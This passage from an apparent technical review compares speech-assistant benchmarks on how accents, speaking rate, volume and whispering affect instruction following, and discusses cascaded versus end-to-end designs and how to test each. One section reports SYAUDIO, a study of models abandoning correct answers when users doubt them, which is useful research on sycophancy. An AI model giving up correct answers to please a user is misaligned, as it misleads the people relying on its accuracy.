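| GPT-4o-Audio | 85.74 | +1.85 | −1.25 | +6.67 | +2.40 | +2.22 |
| MiMo-Audio | 84.07 | −1.12 | −6.87 | +2.66 | 0.00 | +1.67 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 79.26 | +0.56 | +0.63 | −5.33 | +3.20 | +1.11 |
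| Baichuan-Audio | 77.96 | +4.81 | 0.00 | +8.00 | +7.20 | +6.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.74 | −0.56 | −0.62 | 0.00 | +4.80 | −4.44 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 69.63 | −1.85 | −1.26 | +12.00 | −6.40 | −5.00 |
| Kimi-Audio | 45.74 | −20.00 | −30.00 | −1.34 | −4.00 | −30.00 |

Eight of the nine models changed by less than 5 points overall, and their average change was a gain of 0.4. The published scores imply that there were 32 requests in the Tianjin accent, 15 in Beijing, 25 in Dongbei and 36 in Sichuan. With only 15 Beijing requests, rating one reply a point higher adds 1.3 points to the Beijing score. Step-Audio 2 mini's 12-point gain with that accent therefore comes from only nine rating points across 15 replies.

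Kimi-Audio is the exception, losing 30 points with both the Tianjin and Sichuan accents, or 1.5 points on the original rating scale. Part of the loss may come from how clearly it speaks rather than how well it understands speech. Hu and colleagues scored a transcript of each spoken reply, and in another part of the benchmark they found that Kimi-Audio's speech was often too unclear to transcribe accurately. If accented requests made its replies less clear, the ratings would fall even if the wording was good.

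GLM-4-Voice's score fell from 18.31% to 9.67% with SpeechInstructBench's synthetic Sichuan voice but rose by 1.1 points with VCB Bench's human Sichuan speakers. The human speakers may have had milder accents. The tasks also differ, because VCB Bench rates replies to conversational requests, whereas SpeechInstructBench uses rules to check whether replies meet constraints. VCB Bench's small changes therefore don't show that regional accents are harmless when users give precise instructions.

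### Accents and task completion

A phone agent has to understand a caller over many turns, so an accent has more chances to cause an error. *τ-Voice* tested three such agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, on customer-service tasks. They completed 31–51% of the tasks in clean conditions and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking combined.

The researchers also tested each of these changes separately on the 114 retail tasks. Accents alone lowered the share of tasks completed from 48% to 30% for xAI, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI and from 45% to 44% for Google. The average drop was about 10 percentage points for accents, compared with 7 for turn-taking and 4 for noise.

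The callers differed in more than accent, however. The baseline used two simulated American callers, one calm and one impatient. The accent condition used five others:

- a Bengali man who speaks slowly and sounds far from the phone
- a woman from Sichuan who speaks quickly
- a hurried, slightly annoyed French-speaking man from Senegal
- a hurried, slightly annoyed woman from Maharashtra in India
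- an American-sounding role with no stated accent, a white woman in her eighties.

The description of the elderly caller mentions only her age and background, so a fifth of the "accent" condition may involve no unfamiliar accent. Some of the drop could come from age, speaking rate, mood or distance from the microphone. All the voices were synthetic, and the researchers call the accent results indicative rather than definitive.

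Part of xAI's 18-point drop may also be due to chance. Its agent completed 30% of retail tasks with the accented callers alone but 39% when the test added noise and interruptions to the same voices, and these extra difficulties are unlikely to have helped. In another comparison, with two runs of every task, a 13.2-point drop for xAI was only just statistically significant. OpenAI's 11-point drop with accents is therefore uncertain, and Google's 1-point drop is indistinguishable from zero.

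Reviewers examined 91 failed calls, from both clean and realistic conditions, and found that agents most often failed when checking the caller's identity. The agents misheard names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't open the account. An accent that changes how a caller pronounces the names of a few letters could make an agent fail a task that it otherwise understood.

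*EVA-Bench* (2026) also tests accent separately from noise, using 90 scenarios. Accented speech lowered task completion by an average of 10 points in cascaded systems and by 17 in the worst one. No end-to-end model had a significant loss on any accuracy measure. With accents and noise together, cascaded systems lost 19 points on average, while the end-to-end average stayed within 5 points of the baseline.

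These results seem to conflict with *τ-Voice*, where all three agents were end-to-end and two lost more than 10 points. The different callers and models may explain the discrepancy. *EVA-Bench* also used only 90 scenarios, which may have been too few to detect a moderate drop in a single model.

There is less evidence on how accent affects the newest commercial voice models. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests Grok Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live, and the best system completed 44.7% of calls. It compares different background sounds, and angry callers with calm ones, but those comparisons don't isolate the effect of accent. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) includes accents in its scenarios, but it says that the test doesn't isolate their effects and recommends varying accent and dialect while keeping the task fixed.

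### British accents in banking requests

Haq and colleagues at the bank NatWest measured how accents affect transcription and the resulting commands. Their 90 speakers read from a pool of 200 financial questions, producing 2,919 usable recordings. The system was a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribed each recording and a language model turned the transcript into a command for the bank's software. A command counted as correct only if all five of its fields, such as the time period and the filter, matched the reference. This tests whether a cascade interprets requests correctly, but not whether its replies meet constraints such as a word limit.

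The table gives word error rates in percent, averaged over clean recordings and five kinds of degraded audio. Fine-tuning means further training, in this case on British-accented financial requests.

| Recogniser | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron | 18.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
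| Parakeet | 16.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 2.7 |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.6 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 12.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 9.4 |

The "other British" group had the highest error rate in eight of the 11 configurations. It also had the lowest share of correct commands under most audio conditions for every recogniser. Because the group combines several accents, the results don't show whether Welsh, Northern Irish or another accent caused most of the errors.

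The most severe failure affected Scottish speakers, but only when Qwen3-ASR processed the audio in one-second chunks to imitate live transcription. Given the whole recording, the same model had an error rate of 11.4% for Scottish speech, slightly below its rate for Southern English. The model could therefore recognise Scottish accents, and the problem was processing the audio in chunks. A test that used only complete recordings would miss this failure.

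Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by about a third for both Nemotron and Parakeet. Nemotron's error rate fell in every group, including non-British speakers, so some of the improvement may come from learning banking vocabulary rather than accents. Its share of correct commands on clean recordings rose from 75.5% to 78.2%. Parakeet's overall error rate barely changed, its error rate for non-British speakers rose slightly, and its share of correct commands didn't improve.

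Recognisers with lower word error rates usually led to more correct commands (correlation −0.93), but the effect of an error depends on which word is wrong. The recognisers sometimes changed "60 days" to "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant would then calculate spending over the wrong period without any sign of a problem. In another case, a recogniser turned "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" into "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The language model produced no command, so the user would at least know to try again.

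Only 56.3% of 2,703 transcriptions had the name of one common British retailer right, and 43.3% of 61,786 transcriptions reproduced "last quarter" word for word. These figures combine speakers from all the accent groups, so they don't show how many of the errors were due to accent.

Conversely, a poor transcript can still contain the words needed to carry out a command. With another person talking in the background, Qwen3-ASR's chunked version had a word error rate of 49.8%, yet 67% of the resulting commands were correct. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it preserved important words such as "groceries" more often than some recognisers with lower error rates.

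## Testing speaking rate and loudness

Speaking rate and loudness have numerical scales, unlike emotion and accent, so a tester can play the same request at a series of levels. A single "fast" or "quiet" condition can mislead, because an assistant's score may hold steady over a wide range and then fall sharply past a threshold. The instruction-following rates in this table are invented:

| Speed (multiple of normal) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
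|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-following rate | 71% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 62% | 35% |

Speech at 1.25 times normal speed causes no drop, and speech at double speed causes a drop of 45 points, so a tester who tried only one of these speeds would not learn where the sharp fall begins. The full series shows that it begins between 1.5 and 1.75 times normal speed, and a further test at 1.6 could narrow that range. For loudness, the tester can lower the volume in equal steps, such as 10 decibels, until the speech is barely audible.

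The same requests can serve at every level, but with only 50 of them, chance could shift the apparent threshold or hide it.

### Thresholds in VoiceBench

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested several speaking rates and volumes. A cascade and several end-to-end models answered 199 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers. The results therefore concern question answering, not whether models follow constraints that can be checked by rule.

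The end-to-end models' ratings stayed fairly level between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal speed and declined outside that range, while the cascade's held steady from 0.25 to 2.0 times. The questions average 16 words and 5.7 seconds, or about 173 words per minute, so these ranges correspond to roughly 90 to 260 words per minute for the end-to-end models and 43 to 345 for the cascade.

Three of the end-to-end models (DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio) encode audio with the same version of Whisper that the cascade uses to transcribe speech. Whisper can evidently cope with very fast speech, so these models may lose information after encoding, or their further training may have made the encoder less flexible.

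Some of the loss at very slow speeds could come from the length of the recordings. At a quarter of normal speed, any question that originally lasted more than 7.5 seconds takes over 30 seconds, which is more audio than some of the models could process. Testers who include very slow speech should use short requests so that they don't confuse the effect of speed with the effect of recording length.

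Volume mattered only when it was exceptionally low. A test with one moderately fast voice and one moderately quiet voice would have missed the effects of both speaking rate and volume. These models are old, so current assistants may have different thresholds.

### Fast speech in VCB Bench

Hu and colleagues found much larger losses with fast speech in Chinese. The table gives the average ratings for the 46 requests at both speeds, on the same 100-point scale as the accent results, where the worst possible score is 20.

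| Model | Original speed | Fast | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4-Voice | 88.3 | 39.1 | −49.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 92.6 | 45.7 | −47.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 91.7 | 50.4 | −41.3 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 81.7 | 64.8 | −17.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 83.0 | 69.1 | −13.9 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 95.2 | 86.1 | −9.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 90.0 | 86.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.0 | 93.9 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0.0 |

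Fast speech, echo and elderly speakers lowered scores the most in the benchmark. Hu and colleagues write that GLM-4-Voice fell from over 80 to below 40 under these conditions, but in their detailed scores only fast speech took it below 40. It scored 43.8 with echo and 46.3 with elderly speakers. On the original scale of 1 to 5, fast speech lowered its average rating from 4.4 to 2.0. The judge was told to give a 2 only to replies that partly answer the question or lack accuracy.

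Chance can't explain a loss as large as GLM-4-Voice's, even with only 46 requests. A reply can lose at most 4 rating points, so at least 29 of the 46 replies must have got worse. Even if the changes in rating were as uneven as the scale allows, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about 31 to 67 points.

The small changes are much less certain. Qwen3-Omni lost a total of seven rating points across 46 replies. If the change in rating typically varied by about one point from request to request, the interval around each drop in score would be roughly ±6 points. Qwen2.5-Omni's measured drop of zero is therefore compatible with a modest loss. It also had the lowest score at the original speed, and three models with larger drops gave better replies to fast speech than it did.

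A model's results with accents don't predict its results with fast speech. GPT-4o-Audio scored slightly higher with regional accents than with the control recordings but lost 47 points with fast speech. Kimi-Audio lost 20 points with accents but only 4 with fast speech.

### Why other tests found smaller drops

*PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests comprehension in 110 languages and dialects, with about 800 multiple-choice questions per language. The models hear a passage and answer a question about it. The researchers also played the audio to four openly available models at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal speed, which changed the pitch as well.

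Averaged over the models and three groups of languages, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with slow speech and 2.9 with fast speech. It fell by 10.0 points with strong background noise, but only 2.4 with mild noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that models generally handle changes of speed better than noise, but mild noise had about the same effect as the changes of speed. The ranking depends on how much noise the tester adds and how much they speed up the speech, so it doesn't show that fast speech is a minor problem.

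All four models also appear in VCB Bench:

| Model | PolySpeech-100, major languages | PolySpeech-100, Chinese dialects | VCB Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fun-Audio-Chat | −2.6 | −8.8 | −9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | −3.2 | −1.9 | −41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.2 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | −0.8 | −2.1 | −13.9 |

The first two columns give changes in accuracy at 1.2 times normal speed, and the last gives the change in rating with fast speech. The units differ, but MiMo-Audio's results are too far apart for that to matter much.

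Language doesn't explain the difference. VCB Bench's fast requests are in Chinese, but MiMo-Audio lost only 1.9 points on fast speech in PolySpeech-100's Chinese dialects, which should be harder to understand than ordinary Mandarin.

Scoring probably explains part of it. A model that makes out half of a long passage may still pick the right option among four, and guessing alone gives 25%. A short open-ended request has no options and little context, so one misheard word can ruin the reply. But scoring can only magnify the effect of a model's failure to understand, since Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio had the same requests and the same judge as MiMo-Audio and lost less than 4 points.

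How much the speech was sped up is the most likely main reason why the results differ. A speed of 1.2 times normal is well within the range that VoiceBench's end-to-end models tolerated. Hu and colleagues describe their fast speech only as "rapidly delivered", without stating the speed. If they exceeded MiMo-Audio's threshold but not Qwen2.5-Omni's, that would explain both sets of results. Their recordings are public, so anyone could calculate the speed by comparing the length of each altered file with the original. Playing the same requests to MiMo-Audio at 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times normal speed would then show whether it has such a threshold.

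Cui, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *VoxEval*, tested a wider range of speeds but combined the results into one score for each model. They turned 13,938 multiple-choice knowledge questions into English speech and changed the tempo of each by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. GLM-4-Voice's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 34.7%, and the accuracy of a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55.3% to 54.2%. The other four models scored below the 25% expected from guessing even at normal speed, so their results reveal little about the effect of speed.

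The 2.9-point fall is much smaller than GLM-4-Voice's 49-point loss in VCB Bench, but it is an average, and accuracy may fall only above a certain speed. If the speed factors were spread evenly, a third of the questions were faster than 1.5 times normal speed. If those questions caused the whole loss, accuracy on them fell by about 9 points. GLM-4-Voice also started only 13 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

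Cui and colleagues also raised or lowered the pitch by up to five semitones without changing the tempo. GLM-4-Voice lost 4.2 points and the cascade lost 9.6, more than they lost when the tempo changed. Playing audio at 1.2 times normal speed raises its pitch by about three semitones, so pitch may have caused some of the losses in PolySpeech-100. Time-stretching avoids this problem, but it probably still understates the difficulty of naturally hurried speech.

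### Fast speech and agreement with the user

Speaking rate may also affect whether a model sticks to a correct answer. *Hearing is Believing?* introduces SYAUDIO, a benchmark that measures how often models abandon correct answers when the user suggests something false or objects, typically with a question like "Are you sure about it?" The researchers kept the original question the same and had a synthesiser speak the user's comment at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times normal speed.

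The tests covered two models, Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o mini's audio version, with four sets of questions and six kinds of comment, for 48 combinations in total. Compared with comments spoken at normal speed, fast comments made the models abandon correct answers 1.7 percentage points more often on average, and slow comments 4.8 points less often. For instance, when the user flatly rejected a correct answer to a maths problem, Qwen2-Audio changed it in 72% of cases with slow speech, 80% at normal speed and 82% with fast speech.

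The overall correlation between speaking rate and abandoned answers is weak (0.12) and not statistically significant, partly because the combinations differ so much. Models abandoned anywhere from 4% to 98% of their correct answers. Within individual combinations, fast speech raised the share of correct answers abandoned in 81% of cases and slow speech lowered it in 83%, but the effect was small. Giving the user's doubts or rejections as speech instead of text had a much larger effect, raising the average share from 14.7% to 37.4%.

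The researchers interpret this as over-agreement with the user, but a model that became more agreeable should also accept valid corrections more readily. The models instead corrected their wrong answers 1.6 points less often with fast speech and 2.8 points more often with slow speech. The models may have understood the fast comments less well. Also, the main measure counts any change to a correct answer, even if the new answer isn't the one the user suggested.

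An assistant that changes a correct answer under pressure hasn't necessarily failed to follow an instruction. The result matters most when a hurried user questions a reply that already met the constraints. Single-request tests can't detect that problem.

### Quiet and loud recordings

Volume had little effect in VCB Bench. Hu and colleagues made recordings of 100 requests quieter or louder, apparently 50 of each. The average rating fell by 1.8 points on the 100-point scale for the quieter recordings and 1.0 for the louder ones, and no model's rating fell by more than 3.6 points. Any one of these changes could be due to chance. Eight of the nine models scored lower in each condition, which hints at a small real effect, but all nine were tested on the same recordings, so their results aren't independent. The researchers don't give the change in decibels, so the quieter requests may not have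 been quiet enough to reach a threshold like the one in VoiceBench.

VoxEval raises or lowers the volume by up to 12 decibels, a fourfold change in amplitude. But it combines this with eight other effects, including echo, filtering and clipping, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of loudness.

Turning down a finished recording is also an easy test for the assistant, because it lowers the speech and any background noise by the same amount, whereas a person who speaks softly in a kitchen lowers only the speech. If the user's speech normally reaches the microphone at 60 decibels and a fan's noise at 40, the speech is 20 decibels above the noise. When the user speaks 15 decibels more softly, the difference shrinks to 5.

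PolySpeech-100 covers both situations. Mild noise, about 20 decibels below the speech, lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points, and strong noise, 0–5 decibels below, lowered them by 10.0. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from artificial hiss and multiple-choice questions. Still, they suggest that a soft-spoken user in an ordinary room could get noticeably worse results than a volume test on clean recordings would predict. A more realistic test would keep the noise constant and lower only the speech volume.

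### How software can spoil a loudness test

**Automatic gain control**, common in phones and calling software, continuously measures the incoming sound level and amplifies quiet sound. If the tester plays a soft and a loud request through such a device, both may reach the model at nearly the same level. The test then no longer compares two volumes, so it will find no drop in instruction following. The adjustment also takes time, so the first words may arrive quietly and the rest at normal volume. During pauses, the software may amplify background noise.

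**Level normalisation** can remove differences in overall loudness between files, but some programs amplify each file until its highest peak reaches a fixed level instead of equalising average loudness. A cough or a click can set that peak and leave the speech quiet, so two recordings with the same peak may differ considerably in loudness.

**Clipping** can occur in the loudest versions of a recording. A program can detect it by counting the sample values at the digital maximum. If a louder version has many more of these than the original, the tester should reduce the amplification or report the result as a test of distortion.

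Many systems use a speech detector to decide when someone is speaking and discard the rest of the audio. If part of a request is below the detector's threshold, the recogniser or model never receives those words and the request is incomplete. Performance can therefore fall suddenly as the volume decreases, even if the model could understand much quieter speech. Testing at a series of volumes should reveal this fall.

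Such detectors are useful because speech recognisers sometimes invent words when given near-silence or noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tests this with 1,000 clips of noise, some containing very faint speech, chosen to be hard for detectors and likely to trigger false transcripts. A more sensitive detector would keep more quiet requests but also let through more noise that the recogniser might turn into words. A loudness test should therefore include some recordings without speech, to check whether an improvement on quiet requests comes with a rise in invented ones.

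The tester can catch all of these problems by saving the audio as it enters the model, measuring its level and checking that no words are missing. Sending files directly to the model bypasses most of the product's software, which is useful for testing the model alone. A test of the whole product has to include its microphone and audio processing, because users' speech passes through both.

### Whispering and shouting

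A whisper consists mainly of noise, as *WhispSynth* (2026) explains, so results for a calm recording at low volume may not apply to whispers.

Whispers are also hard to synthesise. *WhispSynth* reports that openly available synthesisers whisper poorly even when given a whispered example or a written instruction to whisper. Some commercial services, such as ElevenLabs and Doubao, can produce natural-sounding whispers. Testers could also use human recordings such as *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025), which contains 30 hours of whispered Mandarin and 30 hours of matching normal speech. They could compare recognition of the two to measure how much whispering impairs it.

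The best evidence on whispering so far comes from dictation software. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) includes recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. With normal speech, every system had a word error rate between 0.8% and 2.5%. With whispered speech, four systems left out 26–32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%.

Such losses would damage many spoken instructions. Leaving out 26–32% of the words in the eight-word fruit request means losing two or three, and the damage depends on which ones. Two of the systems cut off the last three or more words in 4 of 16 whispered clips. The fruit request ends with "the letter e", and without those words the assistant can't know what to avoid.

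The researchers traced the words that Qwen missed to the volume of the audio before it reached the model. In a version of the Whisper model with a speech detector, the detector removed some of the audio. Part of the difficulty with whispered speech may therefore come from loudness and audio processing rather than the recogniser, and developers could fix that part without retraining the model.

As with shouting, a tester can separate the effect of a whisper's loudness from that of its voice quality by matching volumes. This takes four versions of each request: calm speech at normal volume, the same recording turned down to the level of a whisper, a whisper at its natural level, and that whisper amplified to normal volume. If the assistant fails on both quiet versions but follows the amplified whisper, loudness is the problem. If it follows the quiet calm speech but fails on both whispers,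 voice quality is probably the problem.

VCB Bench's louder recordings are amplified speech, not shouts, so the small drops in performance on them don't show that assistants can follow shouted instructions. No published test appears to measure how often assistants satisfy rule-checked constraints in whispered or shouted requests.

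## Comparing models and finding the cause of a drop

A model that follows few whispered requests may have trouble with whispers in particular or with all speech. Testing the same requests as text helps to distinguish these causes, because typed text requires no speech processing. For many models, switching from text to calm speech reduces the number of requests followed far more than any change of voice does.

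### From typed requests to calm speech

Wang and colleagues gave each model the SpeechInstructBench requests as both text and speech. The table shows prompt-level accuracy in English as a percentage, and losses in percentage points. "Worst accent" is the one of the 13 accents on which the model scored lowest.

| Model | Typed | Standard voice | Loss from text to speech | Worst accent | Drop from standard voice |
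|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InSerter | 42.62 | 39.75 | 2.87 | 34.36 | 5.39 |
| DiVA | 66.07 | 27.64 | 38.43 | 24.66 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.63 | 19.82 | 8.81 | 14.97 | 4.85 |
| Megrez | 59.25 | 19.49 | 39.76 | 16.87 | 2.62 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 25.66 | 18.28 | 7.38 | 16.03 | 2.25 |
| BLSP | 31.93 | 14.97 | 16.96 | 10.35 | 4.62 |
| Mini-Omni | 11.67 | 8.14 | 3.53 | 6.61 | 1.53 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 10.37 | 7.04 | 3.33 | 6.16 | 0.88 |

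DiVA followed two-thirds of the typed requests but just over a quarter of the spoken ones. Across the eight models, switching from typed text to calm speech lowered scores by 15.1 points on average, and the average English accent lowered them by only 0.8 more. A developer who wants DiVA to serve Nigerian users better would therefore gain most by improving how it handles speech in general.

A model can also lose more points from a change of voice than from the switch from text to speech. In Chinese, InSerter lost 8.3 points between text and standard speech, and a further 15.8 points with the Wu voice.

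The VoiceBench results from 2024 show a similar pattern on IFEval requests:

| System | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 77.68 | 73.19 | 4.49 |
| Cascade (Whisper and Llama 3.1 8B) | 73.91 | 65.37 | 8.54 |
| DiVA | 68.70 | 34.93 | 33.77 |
| VITA | 48.99 | 18.12 | 30.87 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 45.38 | 10.15 | 35.23 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.70 | 20.73 | 7.97 |

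Both cascades use the same version of Whisper, so their language models received much the same transcripts. GPT-4o's performance dropped about half as much as Llama's, probably because a stronger language model can more often guess what the user said when the transcript is wrong. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the average over all their tests.

LLaMA-Omni contains the same language model as the second cascade, yet it scored 28.5 points lower on typed requests. Audio can't explain the gap, because typed requests contain none. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the extra training that taught the model to handle speech, which seems to have damaged its ability to follow instructions.

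Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, measured this kind of damage directly. They connected a Whisper encoder to the language model Qwen2.5-7B and trained part of the language model on transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning. Before the training, the model met every constraint in 71.35% of IFEval's 541 typed prompts. Afterwards it did so in 59.33%, a net loss of 65 prompts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose by 2.3 points, so the training didn't make the model worse at everything. The study covers only one training run of one model, but the training is the likely cause of the drop because the study compares the same language model before and after it.

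A tester should therefore type the requests into the speech model and, where possible, into the language model it was built from. The typed requests should have the same wording as the spoken ones, with symbols written out as words.

### Comparing models by more than the drop

The size of the drop alone is a poor way to rank the models in the SpeechInstructBench table. InSerter had the largest drop, but it followed more requests in its worst accent (34.36%) than any other model did in the standard voice. Mini-Omni2 had the smallest drop, which is another floor effect.

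A fair comparison needs the neutral score, the drop and the score in the worst voice. The neutral score describes most users' experience if most of them speak in something like the neutral voice, while the worst-voice score describes the experience of the users the model serves least well. The two scores can rank models differently. Qwen2-Audio scored slightly higher than Megrez and GLM-4-Voice in the neutral voice but lower than both in its worst accent. The gaps are only a point or two, so the reversal may be chance, but a buyer who compared only neutral scores would miss it.

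When a test covers many voices, the lowest score is partly due to chance. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the requests to find the worst voice and the other half to measure its score.

### Cascaded and end-to-end models

In 2024, cascades clearly outperformed openly available end-to-end models. On VoiceBench's spoken IFEval requests, even the weaker cascade scored nearly twice as high as the best open end-to-end model, DiVA. But GPT-4o's own audio model scored 74.86%, 1.7 points above the cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. That is a difference of about six of the 345 requests, so the two were about equally good. The open models' weakness was evidently not an unavoidable result of processing audio directly.

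Gosai, Vuong and colleagues compared the two designs in *Audio MultiChallenge*, using models from late 2025. For the test, 47 people recorded 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight turns. In one, a gardener in Florida asks the assistant to include certain facts in every reply, such as each plant's scientific name and whether it is native. Several turns later, the gardener asks how big some fruit trees grow, and the reply should still include those facts. Other conversations test whether the model remembers earlier details, avoids contradicting itself and keeps track when users correct themselves mid-sentence. A language model checks the final reply against human-written criteria, and the reply passes only if it meets them all.

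Gosai and colleagues tested three Gemini models on the users' audio and, separately, on Whisper's transcripts of it. The language model stays roughly constant, so this comparison is much fairer than one between unrelated products. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Model | Audio, 385 ordinary tasks | Transcript, 385 ordinary tasks | Audio, 67 tasks with sound cues or interruptions | Transcript, same 67 tasks |
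|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.58 | 49.87 | 49.25 | 34.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.53 | 45.19 | 43.28 | 32.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 41.56 | 45.71 | 31.34 | 31.34 |

On the ordinary tasks, two models did better with the audio and one did better with the transcript. If switching between audio and transcript changed about 20% of outcomes, the 95% interval for each difference would be roughly ±4.4 points, and only the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which did better with audio, would exclude zero.

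The people recording each conversation kept going until GPT-4o's audio model or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, which puts those two models at a disadvantage when they are tested on that audio again. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored slightly higher with audio than with transcripts.

In a summary for Scale AI, the company behind the test, Siegel writes that end-to-end models still lag behind cascades on tasks that depend on the words. This is true of OpenAI's models: a cascade with GPT-5 passed 51.17% of the ordinary tasks, while GPT Realtime passed only 24.16%. But these two systems contain different language models, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the two designs. Siegel's claim doesn't hold for Gemini 3 Pro, which beat every cascade in the test.

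Of the 120 conversations that test instruction following, Gemini 3 Pro passed about 65%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and the newer open model Qwen3-Omni 27.5%. All the models did worse on rules that apply only in certain situations than on rules that always apply. GPT Realtime passed 26.7% when it replied in text and 20.0% when it replied in speech, so testers comparing two models should use the same form of reply for both.

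None of these comparisons changes the user's delivery, and studies that do change it, or the background sound, have conflicting results. In *VoiceBench*, the cascade tolerated a wider range of speaking rates than the end-to-end models, but in *EVA-Bench*, accents reduced the performance of cascades more. Billa compared end-to-end models with cascades containing the same language model and found that advantages on clean audio reversed by up to 7.6% when the noise was as loud as the speech. A buyer therefore can't judge how well an assistant handles unusual voices just from knowing that it is a cascade.

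### Dividing a drop into two parts

The most useful test for tracing a drop replaces the audio with text. The tester needs the matched recordings from the main experiment and proceeds as follows:

1. Transcribe the calm and the changed version of every request with the same speech recogniser.
2. Give both transcripts to the language model as typed requests and score the replies by the usual rules.
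3. Give the language model the true text.
4. Compare these scores with those for the original audio.

Suppose an end-to-end model follows 80% of calm requests and 70% of whispered ones, and the test gives these invented scores:

| Input | Calm | Whispered | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True text | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Transcript | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Audio | 80% | 70% | 10 |

The recogniser's mistakes on calm speech cost 2 points (85 to 83). Its additional mistakes on whispers cost another 6 (83 to 77). The model's full drop is 10 points, so wrong words account for about 6 of them. The other 4 come from something that a transcript doesn't contain, such as the model's reaction to the whisper itself. In short:

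Later processing = drop with audio − drop with transcripts = 10 − 6 = 4

In a plain cascade, the second and third rows should match except for random variation. If they don't, another part of the product, such as its speech detector, may be responsible.

The accuracy of this division depends on the recogniser, because an end-to-end model may misrecognise different words. If the recogniser is more accurate than the model, the test will count some of the model's recognition errors as errors in later processing. The tester can also ask the model for a transcript, but a model may transcribe a request correctly when asked to and still misinterpret it when asked to carry it out. Running the test with both kinds of transcript gives a range for the part of the drop due to recognition, which shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

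Testers can also check individual requests. If the model fails a whispered request and also fails when given its transcript, the likely cause is a wrong word in the transcript, which the tester can usually find by reading it. If the transcript is correct and the model follows it, something other than a transcription error caused the failure.

Testers can also replace the audio with a correct transcript and a note about the voice, such as "the user is whispering". If adding the note lowers the instruction-following rate, the language model is reacting to the information that the user is whispering.

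The second part of the drop is harder to measure than the first because it is the difference between two drops and contains the noise of both. If 20% of outcomes changed in each comparison and the changes were unrelated, detecting a second part of 4 points would take about 2,000 requests, and SpeechInstructBench has only 454.

Gosai and colleagues also tested the reverse, keeping the words but replacing the voice, by having a synthesiser read transcripts of their users' speech aloud. GPT Realtime's pass rate with text replies rose from 24.16% to 29.35%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 55.58% to 56.62%. The synthetic speech was also slower and tidier and lost some hesitations, so part of GPT Realtime's gain may come from changes in the words rather than the voice.

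### Swapping the recogniser and the language model

A cascade allows a more direct test, because the tester can replace either the speech recogniser or the language model and keep the other the same. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) did this with two recognisers, Wav2Vec and the stronger Whisper, and two language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. It measured question answering on speech with disfluencies such as stuttered sounds, long pauses and restarts. The method would work equally well for accents, emotions or whispers, and for rule-checked instructions.

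With fluent speech, GPT-4o answered 64.39% of the questions correctly from the true text, 60.70% from Whisper's transcripts and 58.13% from Wav2Vec's. Recognition errors therefore lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 6.3 points. The gap is below 3 points according to the accompanying text, which doesn't match these scores. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points, whichever transcript it received.

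The next table shows how much of its fluent-speech accuracy each cascade kept under the most severe version of four conditions.

| Condition | Wav2Vec, GPT-4o mini | Wav2Vec, GPT-4o | Whisper, GPT-4o mini | Whisper, GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White noise | 8% | 9% | 68% | 70% |
| Long pauses | 56% | 66% | 87% | 88% |
| Repeated sounds within words | 59% | 68% | 48% | 58% |
| Question followed by a long digression | 53% | 54% | 52% | 52% |

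In white noise, performance depended almost entirely on the speech recogniser. GPT-4o was no better than its smaller version at making up for errors in Wav2Vec's transcripts, presumably because the transcripts preserved too little of what was said.

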